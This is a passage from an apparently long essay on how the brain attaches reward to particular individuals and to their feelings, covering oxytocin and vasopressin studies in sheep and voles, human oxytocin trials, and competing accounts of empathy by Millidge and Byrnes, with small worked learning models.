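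These experiments show that an innate signal can teach the brain to react to an arbitrary tone or smell. Byrnes infers much more, including a separate predictor for each of many reactions, innate circuits that follow the predictors' outputs, and gates that work through attention. He calls the short-term predictor "rock-solid in my mind", feels "pretty good" about attention and learning rates, and considers the specific social circuits he builds from these parts much more speculative. "Rock-solid" seems too strong for the details of the predictor, because he admits he has no very solid evidence either way on his proposal that small groups of amygdala neurons are each wired to a particular innate reaction.

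### Fear learned from words and from watching others

Experiments on people are more relevant to the telephone call, because a tone is a much simpler input than a concept. In 1995, Bechara and colleagues described a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. She could say which color had come before a loud noise, but her skin showed no reaction to that color. Another patient, with damage to the hippocampus, which helps form memories of events, had the skin reaction but could not say which color had come before the noise. This suggests that people use at least partly separate systems to know that something predicts an unpleasant event and to react to it, as we would expect if a predictor reads from a world model.

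Words can engage the reacting system without any direct experience. In a 2001 study, Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might receive a shock while one colored square was on the screen, but not while another was. Nobody received a shock, but the "threat" square still produced more activity in the left amygdala, and this activity was related to how much the volunteers sweated. The predictor model can explain this naturally if the instruction linked the square, in the world model, to the idea of a shock, which already had a strong weight from earlier experience of pain. The scans do not test this explanation.

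In 2004, Olsson and Phelps compared three ways of learning to fear a face. Some volunteers received shocks while looking at it, some watched another person receive them, and the rest were only told about the shocks. All three groups later sweated more when they saw the face. But when the researchers showed it too briefly for the volunteers to notice, only the first two groups reacted. Instruction seems to have worked only through conscious thought about the shock. Although the volunteers who watched were never shocked, they had apparently connected the face to the reaction more directly, so seeing another person in pain may itself have supplied a teaching signal.

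## How oxytocin and vasopressin attach reward to one individual

A predictor for spiders should respond to every spider, but some reactions have to be limited to one individual. A ewe suckles her own lamb and butts away others of the same age and breed. A male prairie vole, a small North American rodent, huddles with one female and attacks unfamiliar ones. Genes cannot encode how to recognize that particular lamb or female, because every individual has a new combination of smell, voice and appearance.

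A common explanation relies on two things that genes can specify. One is an event, such as birth or mating, that releases a hormone in the brain. The other is the set of places where neurons have receptors for that hormone. While the hormone is present, the animal learns quickly, and whichever individual it perceives at the time acquires value. In its simplest form the rule would be

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha H\,(r - w_i)\,x_i$$

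where $w_i$ is the value of individual $i$, $r$ is the reward from contact, and $x_i$ is 1 if that individual is present and 0 if not. $H$ is the strength of the hormone signal, between 0 and 1, and it acts as a gate on the learning rate $\alpha$. If $H$ is zero except for a few hours after birth, a lamb that the ewe meets later cannot gain value, however long it stays near her.

Neurons in the hypothalamus make oxytocin and vasopressin, two closely related hormones of nine amino acids each. Oxytocin drives labor contractions and milk release, while vasopressin helps the kidneys retain water. Both also act on neurons in the brain.

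### The ewe and her lamb

A ewe's interest in her newborn begins with amniotic fluid, a cue that all newborn lambs share. According to *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved*, a review of smell in hoofed animals, the fluid repels ewes throughout pregnancy but strongly attracts them around birth. This attraction leads the mother to approach and lick her newborn, which is covered in the fluid. Ewes that have just given birth also prefer a model lamb smeared with the fluid to a clean one, and washing a newborn often disrupts mothering, especially in inexperienced ewes.

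The ewe then learns how her own lamb smells. *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals* reports that this takes two to four hours, after which she rejects all other lambs. She can identify the lamb by smell only within about 25 centimeters, so the two have to stay close together during this period.

In 1983, Keverne, Lévy and colleagues tested whether the physical sensation of giving birth starts maternal bonding. They gave estrogen and progesterone to ewes that were not pregnant, then stimulated the vagina and cervix for five minutes. The ewes soon began to mother newborn lambs that were not theirs. Mothers that had already bonded with their own lambs, and would normally have rejected any other, also accepted a strange lamb after stimulation. Signals from the birth canal are therefore enough to start bonding, even if the ewe's brain has not established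 that the lamb is her own. This works in nature because the newborn beside her at that moment is almost always hers.

Other experiments point to oxytocin as the link. Kendrick, Keverne and Baldwin reported in 1987 that infusing oxytocin into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain made estrogen-treated ewes behave maternally without any stimulation. In 1992 Lévy and colleagues gave first-time mothers an epidural anesthetic, which blocks the sensations of birth and the rise in brain oxytocin that normally follows. Many of these ewes failed to mother their lambs, but infusing oxytocin largely restored the behavior.

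Kendrick, Lévy and Keverne also recorded from the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. Before the ewes gave birth, its output neurons responded mainly to the smell of food, and none responded most to the smell of lambs. Afterwards, many of them did, and a minority responded more to the ewe's own lamb than to a strange one. This helps with the grounding problem because every smell passes through the bulb, so genes can direct hormones and other signals there without specifying which smell will be active when they arrive. The signals don't have to be directed to the concept of one lamb in the cortex, though this works only for an animal that identifies its young by smell.

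It is less clear that the memory of the lamb's smell makes the ewe care for it. *Dairy Buffalo Behavior*, a review that also covers sheep, reports that ewes without a sense of smell could not recognize their lambs and let strange ones suckle. If the learned smell supplied the reward, these ewes should have ignored every lamb. The memory seems instead to exempt one lamb from a rejection that smell would otherwise trigger. The amniotic fluid experiments fit this interpretation, because destroying the lining of the main nasal cavity removed both the repulsion and the clear attraction. The simple rule above is therefore incomplete, because a selective bond needs a reason to reject others as well as a reason to approach one.

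The lamb also has to learn which ewe is its mother. In *Neonatal Suckling, Oxytocin, and Early Infant Attachment to the Mother*, researchers gave newborn lambs a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors, then let them choose between their mother and another ewe when they were 24 hours old. Eight of ten untreated lambs clearly preferred their mother, while the treated lambs chose at random. The drug didn't make the lambs slower to reach a ewe, so sluggishness doesn't explain the result. Blocking receptors for CCK, a hormone that the gut releases during feeding, had earlier produced the same impairment, so oxytocin is probably only one of several signals involved.

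### Pair bonds in prairie voles

Researchers have studied adult bonds most closely in prairie voles, which usually form a lasting pair after mating and raise their young together. Their standard measure is the partner-preference test, which *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* describes. The experimenter tethers the partner in one chamber and a stranger of the same sex as the partner in another, and leaves a third chamber empty. The vole under test can move freely between them, usually for three hours. If it spends time $t_P$ huddling with the partner and $t_S$ with the stranger, a natural score is

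$$I = \frac{t_P - t_S}{t_P + t_S}$$

which runs from –1 (only the stranger) to 1 (only the partner). A score of 0.5 means three times as long with the partner. Meadow voles, a related species that does not form pairs, spend little time with either animal. The score doesn't show whether a vole likes its partner or dislikes strangers, since either would raise it.

*The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that infusing oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles led them to prefer a male they had been living with, and that adding a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented this. Much of the effect seems to depend on the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum that became more active when women looked at babyish faces. Prairie voles have far more oxytocin receptors there than their promiscuous relatives.

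The accumbens also receives dopamine, which carries the prediction error for reward. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* reports that blocking dopamine there prevents males from forming a partner preference. Activating D2-type receptors promotes the preference, while activating D1-type receptors prevents it. *Neural Processing of Facial Attractiveness and Romantic Love* reports that males have more D1-type receptors in the accumbens after two weeks with a female, but not after 24 hours. This delayed increase could help keep a bonded male from forming a second bond.

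In males, vasopressin also matters, mainly in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives much of the accumbens's output and helps control motivation. *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* reports that males with extra vasopressin receptors there preferred their partner after only 17 hours with a female that was not ready to mate, whereas extra receptors in part of the striatum had no such effect. It also reports that reducing the number of receptors in the pallidum eliminated partner preference. Blocking the receptors with a drug before males spent 22 hours with a receptive female had the same result, but the drug had no effect in the medial amygdala or in one part of the thalamus.

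In 2004, Lim and colleagues used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles, which naturally have few there. After living and mating with a female, these males huddled more with her than with a stranger, while untreated males did not. A drug that blocks D2-type dopamine receptors prevented this preference.

The added gene contained no information about any female, so the males must already have been able to tell females apart. The receptors apparently allowed a female's identity to affect a reward circuit that also used dopamine. This is good evidence that genes can make a bond possible by specifying where a receptor goes. But a preference over a few hours in a cage is much less than a prairie vole's lasting partnership, and *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* points out that receptors in the pallidum do not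 seem to explain pair bonding in mammals generally.

### Recognizing an individual

An animal must recognize its partner to prefer it. Mice without oxytocin fail to recognize littermates even after repeated meetings, and giving them oxytocin restores the ability, according to *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress*. Ferguson and colleagues reported in 2001 that injecting oxytocin into the medial amygdala, which receives signals about other animals' smells, was enough to restore it. A drug that weakens a vole's partner preference may therefore impair its memory of the partner rather than make the partner less rewarding.

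The hippocampus is also involved. In 2014 Hitti and Siegelbaum silenced neurons in CA2, a small part of it, and the mice no longer distinguished a familiar mouse from a new one, although most other kinds of memory were normal. Two years later, Okuyama and colleagues identified neurons in the neighboring area CA1 that had been active when a mouse met a particular companion, then used light to reactivate them while giving the mouse either cocaine or a shock to the feet. Mice given cocaine later sought out that companion and mice given shocks avoided it, although the companion had been absent during the training.

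This experiment comes close to directly demonstrating what the puzzle requires, because the researchers attached reward to the memory of one individual. Some of these neurons connect to the nucleus accumbens, so there is a plausible route from recognition to reward. In normal life, contact with the companion would have to supply the reward. The researchers also selected the right neurons themselves, whereas a learning rule has to select them based on whether they are active at the right time.

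Dopamine recordings suggest that a bond makes one individual more rewarding. Pierce and colleagues (2024) trained prairie voles to press levers that opened a door to either their partner or a stranger. The voles released more dopamine in the accumbens when seeking and meeting the partner, but the difference faded after a long separation. Mandarin voles also form pairs, and *Different roles of D1/D2 medium spiny neurons in the nucleus accumbens* found more dopamine when a male sniffed his partner of seven days than when he sniffed a strange female.

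Bonding may also affect the dopamine system more generally. *Dopamine and opioid systems interact within the nucleus accumbens* compared dopamine release triggered by electrical stimulation in bonded and unbonded prairie voles. In the outer part of the accumbens, called the shell, peak release was 34% higher in bonded males and 99% higher in bonded females, with no significant difference in the other parts of the striatum tested. No partner was involved in the measurement, so this change cannot by itself explain why a vole prefers one animal to another, and the memory of the partner must still determine when dopamine is released.

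### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

If voles could learn to value a partner only during a period opened by oxytocin, voles that cannot respond to oxytocin should never form a pair. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, 2023) tested this by editing the oxytocin receptor gene in vole embryos. They bred three lines with different mutations and confirmed with a radioactive tracer that none had working receptors. Each mutant lived with a normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days, then took the partner-preference test.

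Mutants of both sexes in all three lines preferred their partners about as strongly as normal voles did. The tests covered 56 mutant males and 50 mutant females and used two kinds of apparatus. The mutants also usually attacked strangers more than their partners, although eight males from one line showed no significant difference. Mutant parents cared for their pups normally. Some mothers nursed pups to weaning, though fewer of their pups survived and the survivors weighed less. In mice without the receptor, all the pups die soon after birth because their mothers do not release milk.

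This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the hormone explanation, in which $H$ is oxytocin and learning stops without it. It also shows that prairie voles can recognize a partner without the receptor. But it conflicts with decades of drug experiments, and researchers have proposed several reasons why the results differ.

One possibility, which Berendzen and colleagues suggest, is that the drugs also acted on other, still unidentified receptors. This cannot easily explain every earlier result, because other researchers also disrupted bonding by interfering with the receptor gene's messenger RNA, which reduced the number of oxytocin receptors in the accumbens.

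Larry Young, who did some of the early research on oxytocin in voles, favored the explanation that the mutant voles had compensated during development. In The Transmitter's *‘Mind-blowing’ study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin*, he compares normal voles to an orchestra that has always had a conductor and would struggle if the conductor suddenly left, and the mutants to a street band that never had one. Nirao Shah, one of the study's leaders, replies that early orchestras managed without conductors, and that oxytocin may be one factor among several.

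The evidence on compensation is mixed. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in either hormone or, in a small number of animals, in vasopressin receptors. A follow-up from the same research groups, *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, found fewer neurons making oxytocin and vasopressin in part of the hypothalamus, the opposite of what compensation by these hormones would require. But it also found changes in the activity of hundreds of genes in the accumbens, mostly in females, and many of these genes affect brain development. The mutants' brains therefore differ from normal brains in more than the missing receptor. Removing the receptor from adults that had grown up with it would be a much better test. *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* describes a similar approach, which turns genes up or down in adult voles without cutting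 their DNA.

Redundancy is a related possibility that requires no change during development. Oxytocin can also activate vasopressin receptors, so it may still have had an effect in the mutants, or vasopressin may independently have the same effect. Breeding voles without either receptor would test both ideas.

### Slower bonds and friendships

The remaining explanation is that oxytocin speeds up bonding but is not necessary for it. In the learning rule, losing the receptor would then reduce $H$ without bringing it to zero. Write $k$ for $\alpha H$, the share of the remaining gap that a day of contact closes. With $r = 1$, a partner's value after $n$ days is

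$$w = 1 - (1 - k)^n$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.5 in normal voles and 0.1 in mutants. After one day, the values are 0.50 and 0.10, so the mutants would seem hardly bonded. After seven days, the mutants reach 0.52, about where normal voles were after one day, while normal voles reach 0.99. A one-day experiment and a one-week experiment would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the receptor is necessary. But the mutants should still have a weaker preference after a week, unless the test can't distinguish moderately strong bonds from stronger ones.

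The follow-up study supports this explanation, because the mutants formed a partner preference after a longer time together but not after a short one. The journal's reviewers called the study's evidence solid but wanted larger samples. While answering the reviewers' questions, the researchers found that they had swapped the labels on some animals. They withdrew their claim that normal males choose normal females over mutant ones and said that the error affected none of their other data.

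Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded neural activity in the accumbens while voles met, mated and chose between partners and strangers. Their ten mutant females clearly preferred their partners after only six hours, so they showed no delay in this experiment. They also avoided strange males, whereas mutant females in the follow-up study were more willing than normal females to interact with strange males. The two studies tested the voles in different situations, but both came from the same laboratory, and the disagreement needs an explanation.

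After five days, all ten normal males preferred their partner, compared with five of the nine mutants. Three mutants strongly preferred the stranger. Males that preferred their partner had more accumbens activity when interacting with her than with the stranger, whether or not they had the receptor. The three that preferred the stranger showed little difference. Long and colleagues suggest that oxytocin makes males more alike by suppressing tendencies that would lead some of them away from their partner. Because the study tested only nine mutant males, the true share that prefer the stranger could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The earlier study reported averages, which might have hidden a similar minority.

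Friendships provide further evidence that lacking the oxytocin receptor slows bonding. Prairie voles form selective friendships with others of the same sex, without any mating or birth to release hormones. *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* describes experiments on these friendships in the same mutants. The mutants took up to a week to develop a preference that normal voles formed in a day, according to Neuroscience News' summary, *Friendship Chemistry* (2025). According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*, the mutants' friendships were also less stable, and they often failed to favor companions they knew.

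This kind of friendship resembles the woman's tie to Anna more than a pair bond does. If the result applies to people, oxytocin might help determine how quickly a friend becomes special and how stable that attachment is. But a vole that prefers to huddle with a friend might not be upset when that friend is hurt, and the partner-preference test doesn't measure whether it is.

### Studies of people

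Researchers cannot remove a person's oxytocin receptors, so most human experiments use a nasal spray. In the best-known experiment, Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that men who had inhaled oxytocin trusted strangers with more money in an investment game. In 2015, Nave, Camerer and McCullough reviewed attempts to repeat this result and found that the average effect was not reliably different from zero. A much larger replication by Declerck and colleagues in 2020 also found no overall effect on trust. In a 2021 clinical trial of 290 autistic children and teenagers, Sikich and colleagues found that those who used oxytocin for 24 weeks did about as well in social functioning as those who used a placebo.

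A 2013 study by Scheele and colleagues addresses individual bonds more directly. Men who had inhaled oxytocin found their partner's face more attractive, and their nucleus accumbens responded to it more strongly. Oxytocin did not have these effects for the faces of other familiar women. A bonding hormone might be expected to act this way, but the study had only 40 participants, and small oxytocin studies have often failed to replicate.

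The spray is also a crude substitute for natural release. Johnson, Zweig and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, point out that administered oxytocin breaks down quickly, enters the brain poorly and acts on more than one kind of receptor. The failures are therefore weak evidence about the oxytocin a woman's own brain releases when she gives birth, though for the same reasons a positive result would not be easy to interpret.

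## Three accounts of how another's feelings come to matter

Bonding hormones may help make one individual special, but they do not explain why that individual's pain should matter to anyone else. Only Anna feels the pain in her leg, so some mechanism must connect it to an innate circuit in the brain of the woman on the telephone.

Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of how another's feelings come to matter to a person. According to the generalization account, what a person learns about her own pain generalizes to the pain of others. According to the gated-reading account, innate circuits briefly use a person's own predictors of feeling to read what somebody else feels. According to the association account, other people's happiness becomes valuable to a person through ordinary conditioning, because it has often come with something good for her.

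### Generalization from one's own pain

Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy arises from how brains learn to estimate reward, so evolution did not have to build it specially. No animal can experience the reward of every possible situation, so its brain learns a *reward model*, a function that estimates reward from activity in the brain's world model. It is more efficient for the world model to use the same concept of pain for everyone, because separate concepts for "my pain" and "someone else's pain" would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. The activity representing one's own pain therefore overlaps with the activity representing another's, and a reward model that has learned to treat the first as bad will tend to treat the second as bad too.

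Millidge distinguishes the wish to help, which comes from an error in the reward model, from two related capacities. Working out what other people think requires only good prediction, and a completely selfish planner could do it well. The jolt people feel when they see someone hurt comes from predictors of bodily reactions, which respond to the other person's pain as if the observer were about to be hurt.

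His account predicts that empathy varies by degree and is stronger for those who resemble us. He points out that people empathize more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. This fits the prediction but isn't strong support for it, because people also have more good experiences with their own group, and the other accounts can explain the group difference that way.

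Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that learning would soon remove the spillover. Tofu and feta look alike, and people pick up both with a fork. A child who likes tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time, but she finds out with her first bite whether she likes it. An adult's opinion of one has no effect on her opinion of the other. Similarly, the thoughts "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" have something in common, but only the first comes with a taste and a full stomach. A baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, until the reward model learns that other people's hugs don't feel like anything to the baby.

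### A small model of the dispute

A linear reward model makes the disagreement exact. It describes each situation by three features (pain, self, other), each either 1 or 0, and estimates the situation's value by adding the weights of the active features. One's own pain is (1,1,0) and has a true value of –1. Another's pain is (1,0,1) and has a true value of 0, because it triggers no primary reward in a purely selfish learner. The weights start at zero and are updated by the same error-correcting rule as the spider predictor's weights.

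If the learner experiences only its own pain, "pain" and "self" are always active together, so they get equal weights, like the spider and the cellar corner. The weights become (–1/2, –1/2, 0). Once the learner has also had enough experience of other people's pain, the weights become (–1/3, –2/3, 1/3).

| Experience so far | Own pain (1,1,0) | Another's pain (1,0,1) | Pain with no known owner (1,0,0) |
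|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain only | –1 | –1/2 | –1/2 |
| Own and others' pain | –1 | 0 | –1/3 |

The first row shows Millidge's spillover, and the second shows Byrnes's reply. The correction can be fast. With a learning rate of 0.1, each encounter with another's pain removes a fifth of the remaining error, so ten in a row would shrink the value from –0.5 to about –0.05. Greater similarity between the two situations delays the separation but doesn't prevent it. If they share nine features and each has one of its own, the spillover starts at –0.9 but still ends at 0.

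Some of the spillover remains if the learner doesn't register whose pain it is, as when someone hears a groan in the dark. This might explain a brief wince, but it cannot explain the woman's reaction, because she knows that the leg is Anna's.

The result depends on which features the world model supplies. Suppose the learner also finds out that being free of pain itself, (0,1,0), and seeing another person free of pain, (0,0,1), are both worth 0. No set of three weights fits all four situations. If they are equally common, the weights with the smallest squared error are (–1/2, –1/4, 1/4), and another's pain has a value of –1/4 however long the training lasts. Adding a fourth feature that is active only for "my own pain" brings that value to 0, because the new feature can have a weight of –1 and the others 0. Byrnes argues in effect that the brain must have such features, since a world model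 that confused one's own pain with another's would make terrible predictions. That seems right for adults, who almost never wonder which of two people has been hurt.

A brain has to learn the features that the model is given. It also seems to predict separate bodily reactions, where the model has a single output, and some of those predictions may be slower to correct. Tensing the stomach takes so little effort that Byrnes would accept 50 false alarms to soften one blow. He supposes that the brain learns only weakly from such mistakes. That may be why adults still cringe when they see someone punched, though cringing is much less than being willing to give something up for another person.

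Most importantly, the model assumes that another's pain has a true value of 0. If an innate circuit produces a real negative signal when a friend is hurt, the learner has nothing to unlearn. Millidge makes a similar point in his reply to Byrnes in the comments under his essay. He agrees that much empathy fades and says people become desensitized to sights they see often. Where empathy lasts, he suggests, another brain region receives the spillover signal, determines whether it concerns a friend or an enemy, and returns an actual reward or punishment.

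This would preserve empathy, but most of Byrnes's point would still stand, because the added mechanism would sustain empathy and generalization would only supply its input. Byrnes asked how the region tells a friend from an enemy and what it does with the signal. His own account is an attempt to answer those questions.

### Reading another's feelings through one's own

Byrnes published this account in 2024, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and revised the preprint version in May 2026. It replaced an earlier proposal of his about spatial attention, which he now calls wrong. The new mechanism has five steps:

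1. Innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and smell switch on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a conspecific". A learned predictor can also switch it on, so the person need not be present.
2. This signal withdraws attention from one's own body for a fraction of a second. Normally, the cortex's concepts of feeling have to match what the body reports. With that constraint gone, they settle into whatever fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person.
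3. A predictor reads these concepts. It has learned only at moments when attention was on one's own body, so it has learned something that sounds trivial, such as that the concept of pleasure goes with actual pleasure. Now it responds to the other person's apparent pleasure. Its learning rate is zero at such moments, so nothing corrects it.
4. An innate circuit combines the two signals. If the conspecific signal is on and the predictor indicates pleasure, then somebody else seems to be pleased.
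5. The circuit issues a reward or a punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend and how much the encounter seems to matter.

A child smiles when she is happy, and her world model links smiling with pleasure while she attends to her own feelings. When she later sees a boy smile, the link activates the concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds. Millidge relies on the same overlap between "I am happy" and "he is happy", but in this account the gate in step 3 keeps the predictor from learning that his happiness gives her no pleasure of her own.

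The brain needs more than one predictor for the same feeling. In Byrnes's example of a tyrannical boss named Zoe, one predictor of arousal reads from visual concepts and learns that her employee will be stressed when she comes near. Another reads from concepts of bodily feeling and responds when Zoe herself seems stressed, and only this one carries information about her feelings.

Byrnes gives the last step as a diagram. As a formula it is roughly

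$$r = A\,F\,u$$

where $u$ is the other person's apparent pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative), $F$ is the friend-or-enemy variable, $A$ is one's own momentary arousal, and $r$ is the resulting primary reward. Suppose Anna's pain gives $u = -1$. If Anna is a close friend whose news matters a great deal, with $F = 0.9$ and $A = 0.8$, the result is –0.72. For an equally important enemy, with $F = -0.9$, it is +0.72, which is schadenfreude. For a pleasant acquaintance, with $F = 0.2$ and $A = 0.3$, it is only –0.06.

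The account therefore relies heavily on the friend-or-enemy variable. Byrnes suggests that it rises when thoughts of a person coincide with anything good, such as a meal when one is hungry, and that many other innate circuits also affect it. He guesses that it consists of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness, but he doesn't know where they are. He is also unsure where the conspecific signal is, but he proposes looking for it by finding an innate face detector, tracing its outputs, and studying each target in turn.

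Innate social reactions can therefore respond only to what others seem to feel, and not directly to what they see or think. No circuit in the hypothalamus can use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the hypothalamus can use pain, arousal or warmth because it has its own signals for these. Recognizing that Zoe is stressed may take no more than a learned link between her and the concept of stress, and Byrnes warns against imagining anything like a deliberate effort to see the world through her eyes.

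### The drive for approval

Byrnes derives a second motive, the drive to be liked, from the same circuit, without adding another innate one. When Zoe makes eye contact with someone, she strongly activates his innate detectors, and she is usually thinking about him. The same is true when she turns to face him or says "hey" to him. His circuit is therefore most sensitive to Zoe's feelings when she is thinking about him, so he learns to want her to feel pleasure when she thinks about him.

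This changes his earlier explanation of examples like the Tom Hanks one. He used to think people want approval from those they admire, but he now thinks they want it from anyone whose opinion feels important, as long as that person isn't an enemy. His nine-year-old son constantly tried to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolized him.

Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the wish for approval don't rise and fall together across people, though one might expect them to if the same circuit produces both. His explanation is that people differ in what sets the circuit off. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He predicts, but hasn't checked, that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, tend toward wanting approval more than toward compassion.

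In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

Sympathy reward can make a friend's suffering unpleasant, but looking away relieves the unpleasantness as well as helping does, usually with less effort. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, is doing fine or is hardly a person. The circuit alone would therefore make people much less reliable friends than most hope to have. Byrnes says the puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is approval reward, because it is pleasant to imagine being seen as kind. He also mentions love, a general drive to think about other people,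 and anxiety, which can hold attention on something unpleasant.

Byrnes also applies approval reward to honesty, fashion and pride. He supposes that people often imagine how they look to others and get a faint reward from it. One reader objected that people feel guilty about things nobody will ever discover. Byrnes replied that believing a secret is safe doesn't stop the visceral reaction, much as knowing that a spider is sealed in a box doesn't make it comfortable to sit on the box. He may be right, but his reply makes the theory harder to refute.

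Byrnes calls his examples of social circuits "oversimplified at best". Their main support is that they fit together and match everyday experience. No one has recorded the withdrawal of attention in step 2 or found the friend-or-enemy neurons.

### Association with one's own rewards

In the association account, signs of another person's happiness come to predict good things, as when a baby's mother smiles and then feeds her, or a teammate's success wins the match. This requires no gate and no overlap between self and other. In the small model, this learning replaces the true value of 0 with one that depends on what has followed other people's feelings.

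Smiles and direct gaze seem to encourage kindness. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, a 2015 review, reports that smiling faces increase helping and cooperation even in one-off encounters, and that pictures of eyes increased anonymous giving in several studies, though at least one study did not find this. But two-day-old newborns already look longer at happy faces and at faces that look back at them, so some of the appeal of these cues may be innate. A learned response to smiles also wouldn't explain the woman's case, because she couldn't see Anna's face.

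Psychologists at the University of Southern California, led by Yi Zhang, tested whether people can attach reward to a mental state itself. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. Wachtel writes in the university's summary, *How the Brain Learns to Care*, that participants watched a cartoon character in everyday scenes, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed whether the participant had gained or lost. The character's happiness predicted the participant's gains in congruent training and losses in incongruent training.

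People who had congruent training later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes, even when no rewards followed. They also worked harder for rewards while viewing the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and picking one it would like sometimes left them with fewer points. Those who had learned to link its happiness with reward were more likely to pick that card anyway, or hesitated longer before picking another.

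The character had no voice or facial features, according to Earth.com's *Empathy can be taught through simple reward training*, so participants could not have copied its expression or responded to a smile. They had to infer its feelings from what happened to it, much as the woman infers Anna's. Their reactions to the new scenes also suggest that they had learned more than a response to particular pictures.

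The study shows that association can shift concern, but not that association creates it. The participants were adults who already knew how to care about people, and some of their ordinary concern may have carried over to the character. Because the study compared congruent with incongruent training, it is also unclear whether congruent training raised concern above its usual level or incongruent training lowered it. Wachtel describes the effect as "subtle but meaningful". The study used an online game with a cartoon character, which is very different from caring about a friend for decades.

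A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* extended the association account, arguing that people may learn to be kind without any special drive, because children depend on others and being nice brings good results in almost every environment. Byrnes answered that people adjust when their circumstances change. Being forbidden to drive as a child did not leave him with a lasting dislike of driving. Teenagers often seem indifferent to their parents' happiness even while they depend on them. He added that someone who is kind only for the benefits will betray a friend as soon as betrayal benefits them more. The reader replied that kindness rarely stops being beneficial, so people seldom have a reason to unlearn it. That may explain much ordinary politeness, but it is a less convincing explanation of why some people endure torture to protect others.

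### Persistence, spite and selectivity

The accounts differ on whether concern for another person lasts when it brings no reward. In the simple form of generalization, concern should fade each time someone else's pain does one no harm. In the association account, it should fade when the other person's happiness is no longer followed by reward. In Byrnes's account, it should last, because the predictor doesn't learn at those moments and a friend's pain produces a real negative reward each time. He compares this to fear of a spider, which persists after one closes one's eyes.

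Most adults go on caring about their friends, which favors Byrnes's account, but people who see a lot of suffering often become numb to it. Byrnes thinks they mostly learn to turn their attention elsewhere. Millidge objects that reactions to other people's *pleasure* also fade, although nobody has a reason to avoid noticing it. To test this, researchers could show people many scenes of a stranger's good fortune, make sure they keep attending, and measure whether their bodily reactions decline. In the conditioning study, the effect outlasted the rewards, but testing would have to continue for weeks, with many unrewarded scenes, to distinguish a lasting change from slow extinction.

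Spite is the hardest case for the generalization account. If an enemy's pain overlaps with one's own, it should still be unpleasant, though less so than a friend's, so Millidge needs his additional mechanism to make that pain pleasant. The association account easily explains schadenfreude when a rival's loss is one's own gain, as in incongruent training. It has more trouble with Byrnes's example, in which Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it while alone. He will never see her again and gains nothing from her injury, but the thought of it still pleases him. The event also has to be a misfortune by Alice's standards. If he hated swimming and Alice loved it, her going for a swim would give him no satisfaction.

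Some cases are hard for Byrnes's account to explain too, such as soldiers feeling compassion for a wounded enemy or people admiring a rival. He replies that as our attention shifts, we can go from seeing someone as an enemy to seeing them as a friend and back within a second or two, though we never see them as both at once. A reader suggested recording brow and cheek muscle activity while prompts alternate between a person's admirable and blameworthy sides. Byrnes doubted that the experiment would settle anything, because he could explain either result. This is a serious weakness, because until somebody can measure the friend-or-enemy variable independently of the reactions it is supposed to explain, he can assign it whatever value fits the reaction.

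Selectivity is hard to use as evidence because friends tend to be similar to us, well disposed towards us and good for us all at once. Millidge cites a study that measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Their brains responded at first to pain on both sides, then the response to the other side's pain fell while the response to their own side's rose. A fast reading of another's pain followed by an adjustment fits both his account and Byrnes's. An account based on association would not obviously predict the early response to an opponent's pain.

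The conditioning study is also evidence about selectivity, but Byrnes could reply that participants come to see a character whose happiness brings them money as a friend. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a character who brings participants money every time it appears, whether it is happy or sad. If participants came to care about that character's feelings, liking would be enough to produce concern, as Byrnes's account suggests. If they cared only about a character whose happiness had brought them money, the association account would explain the result better.

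## Emotional contagion and helping in rats and mice

Adults have had decades to learn what other people's feelings mean for them, so it is hard to tell which of the three accounts explains their concern. Researchers have much more control over laboratory rats and mice. They can decide whether a rat has ever felt a shock, which other rats it has lived with and, for a few seconds at a time, which of its neurons can fire.

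Much of this research concerns *emotional contagion*, in which one animal perceives signs of another's emotional state and takes on that state itself. Contagion does not require a wish to help, since a rat that freezes when its neighbor freezes may be afraid only for itself.

### Whether the fear is present from birth

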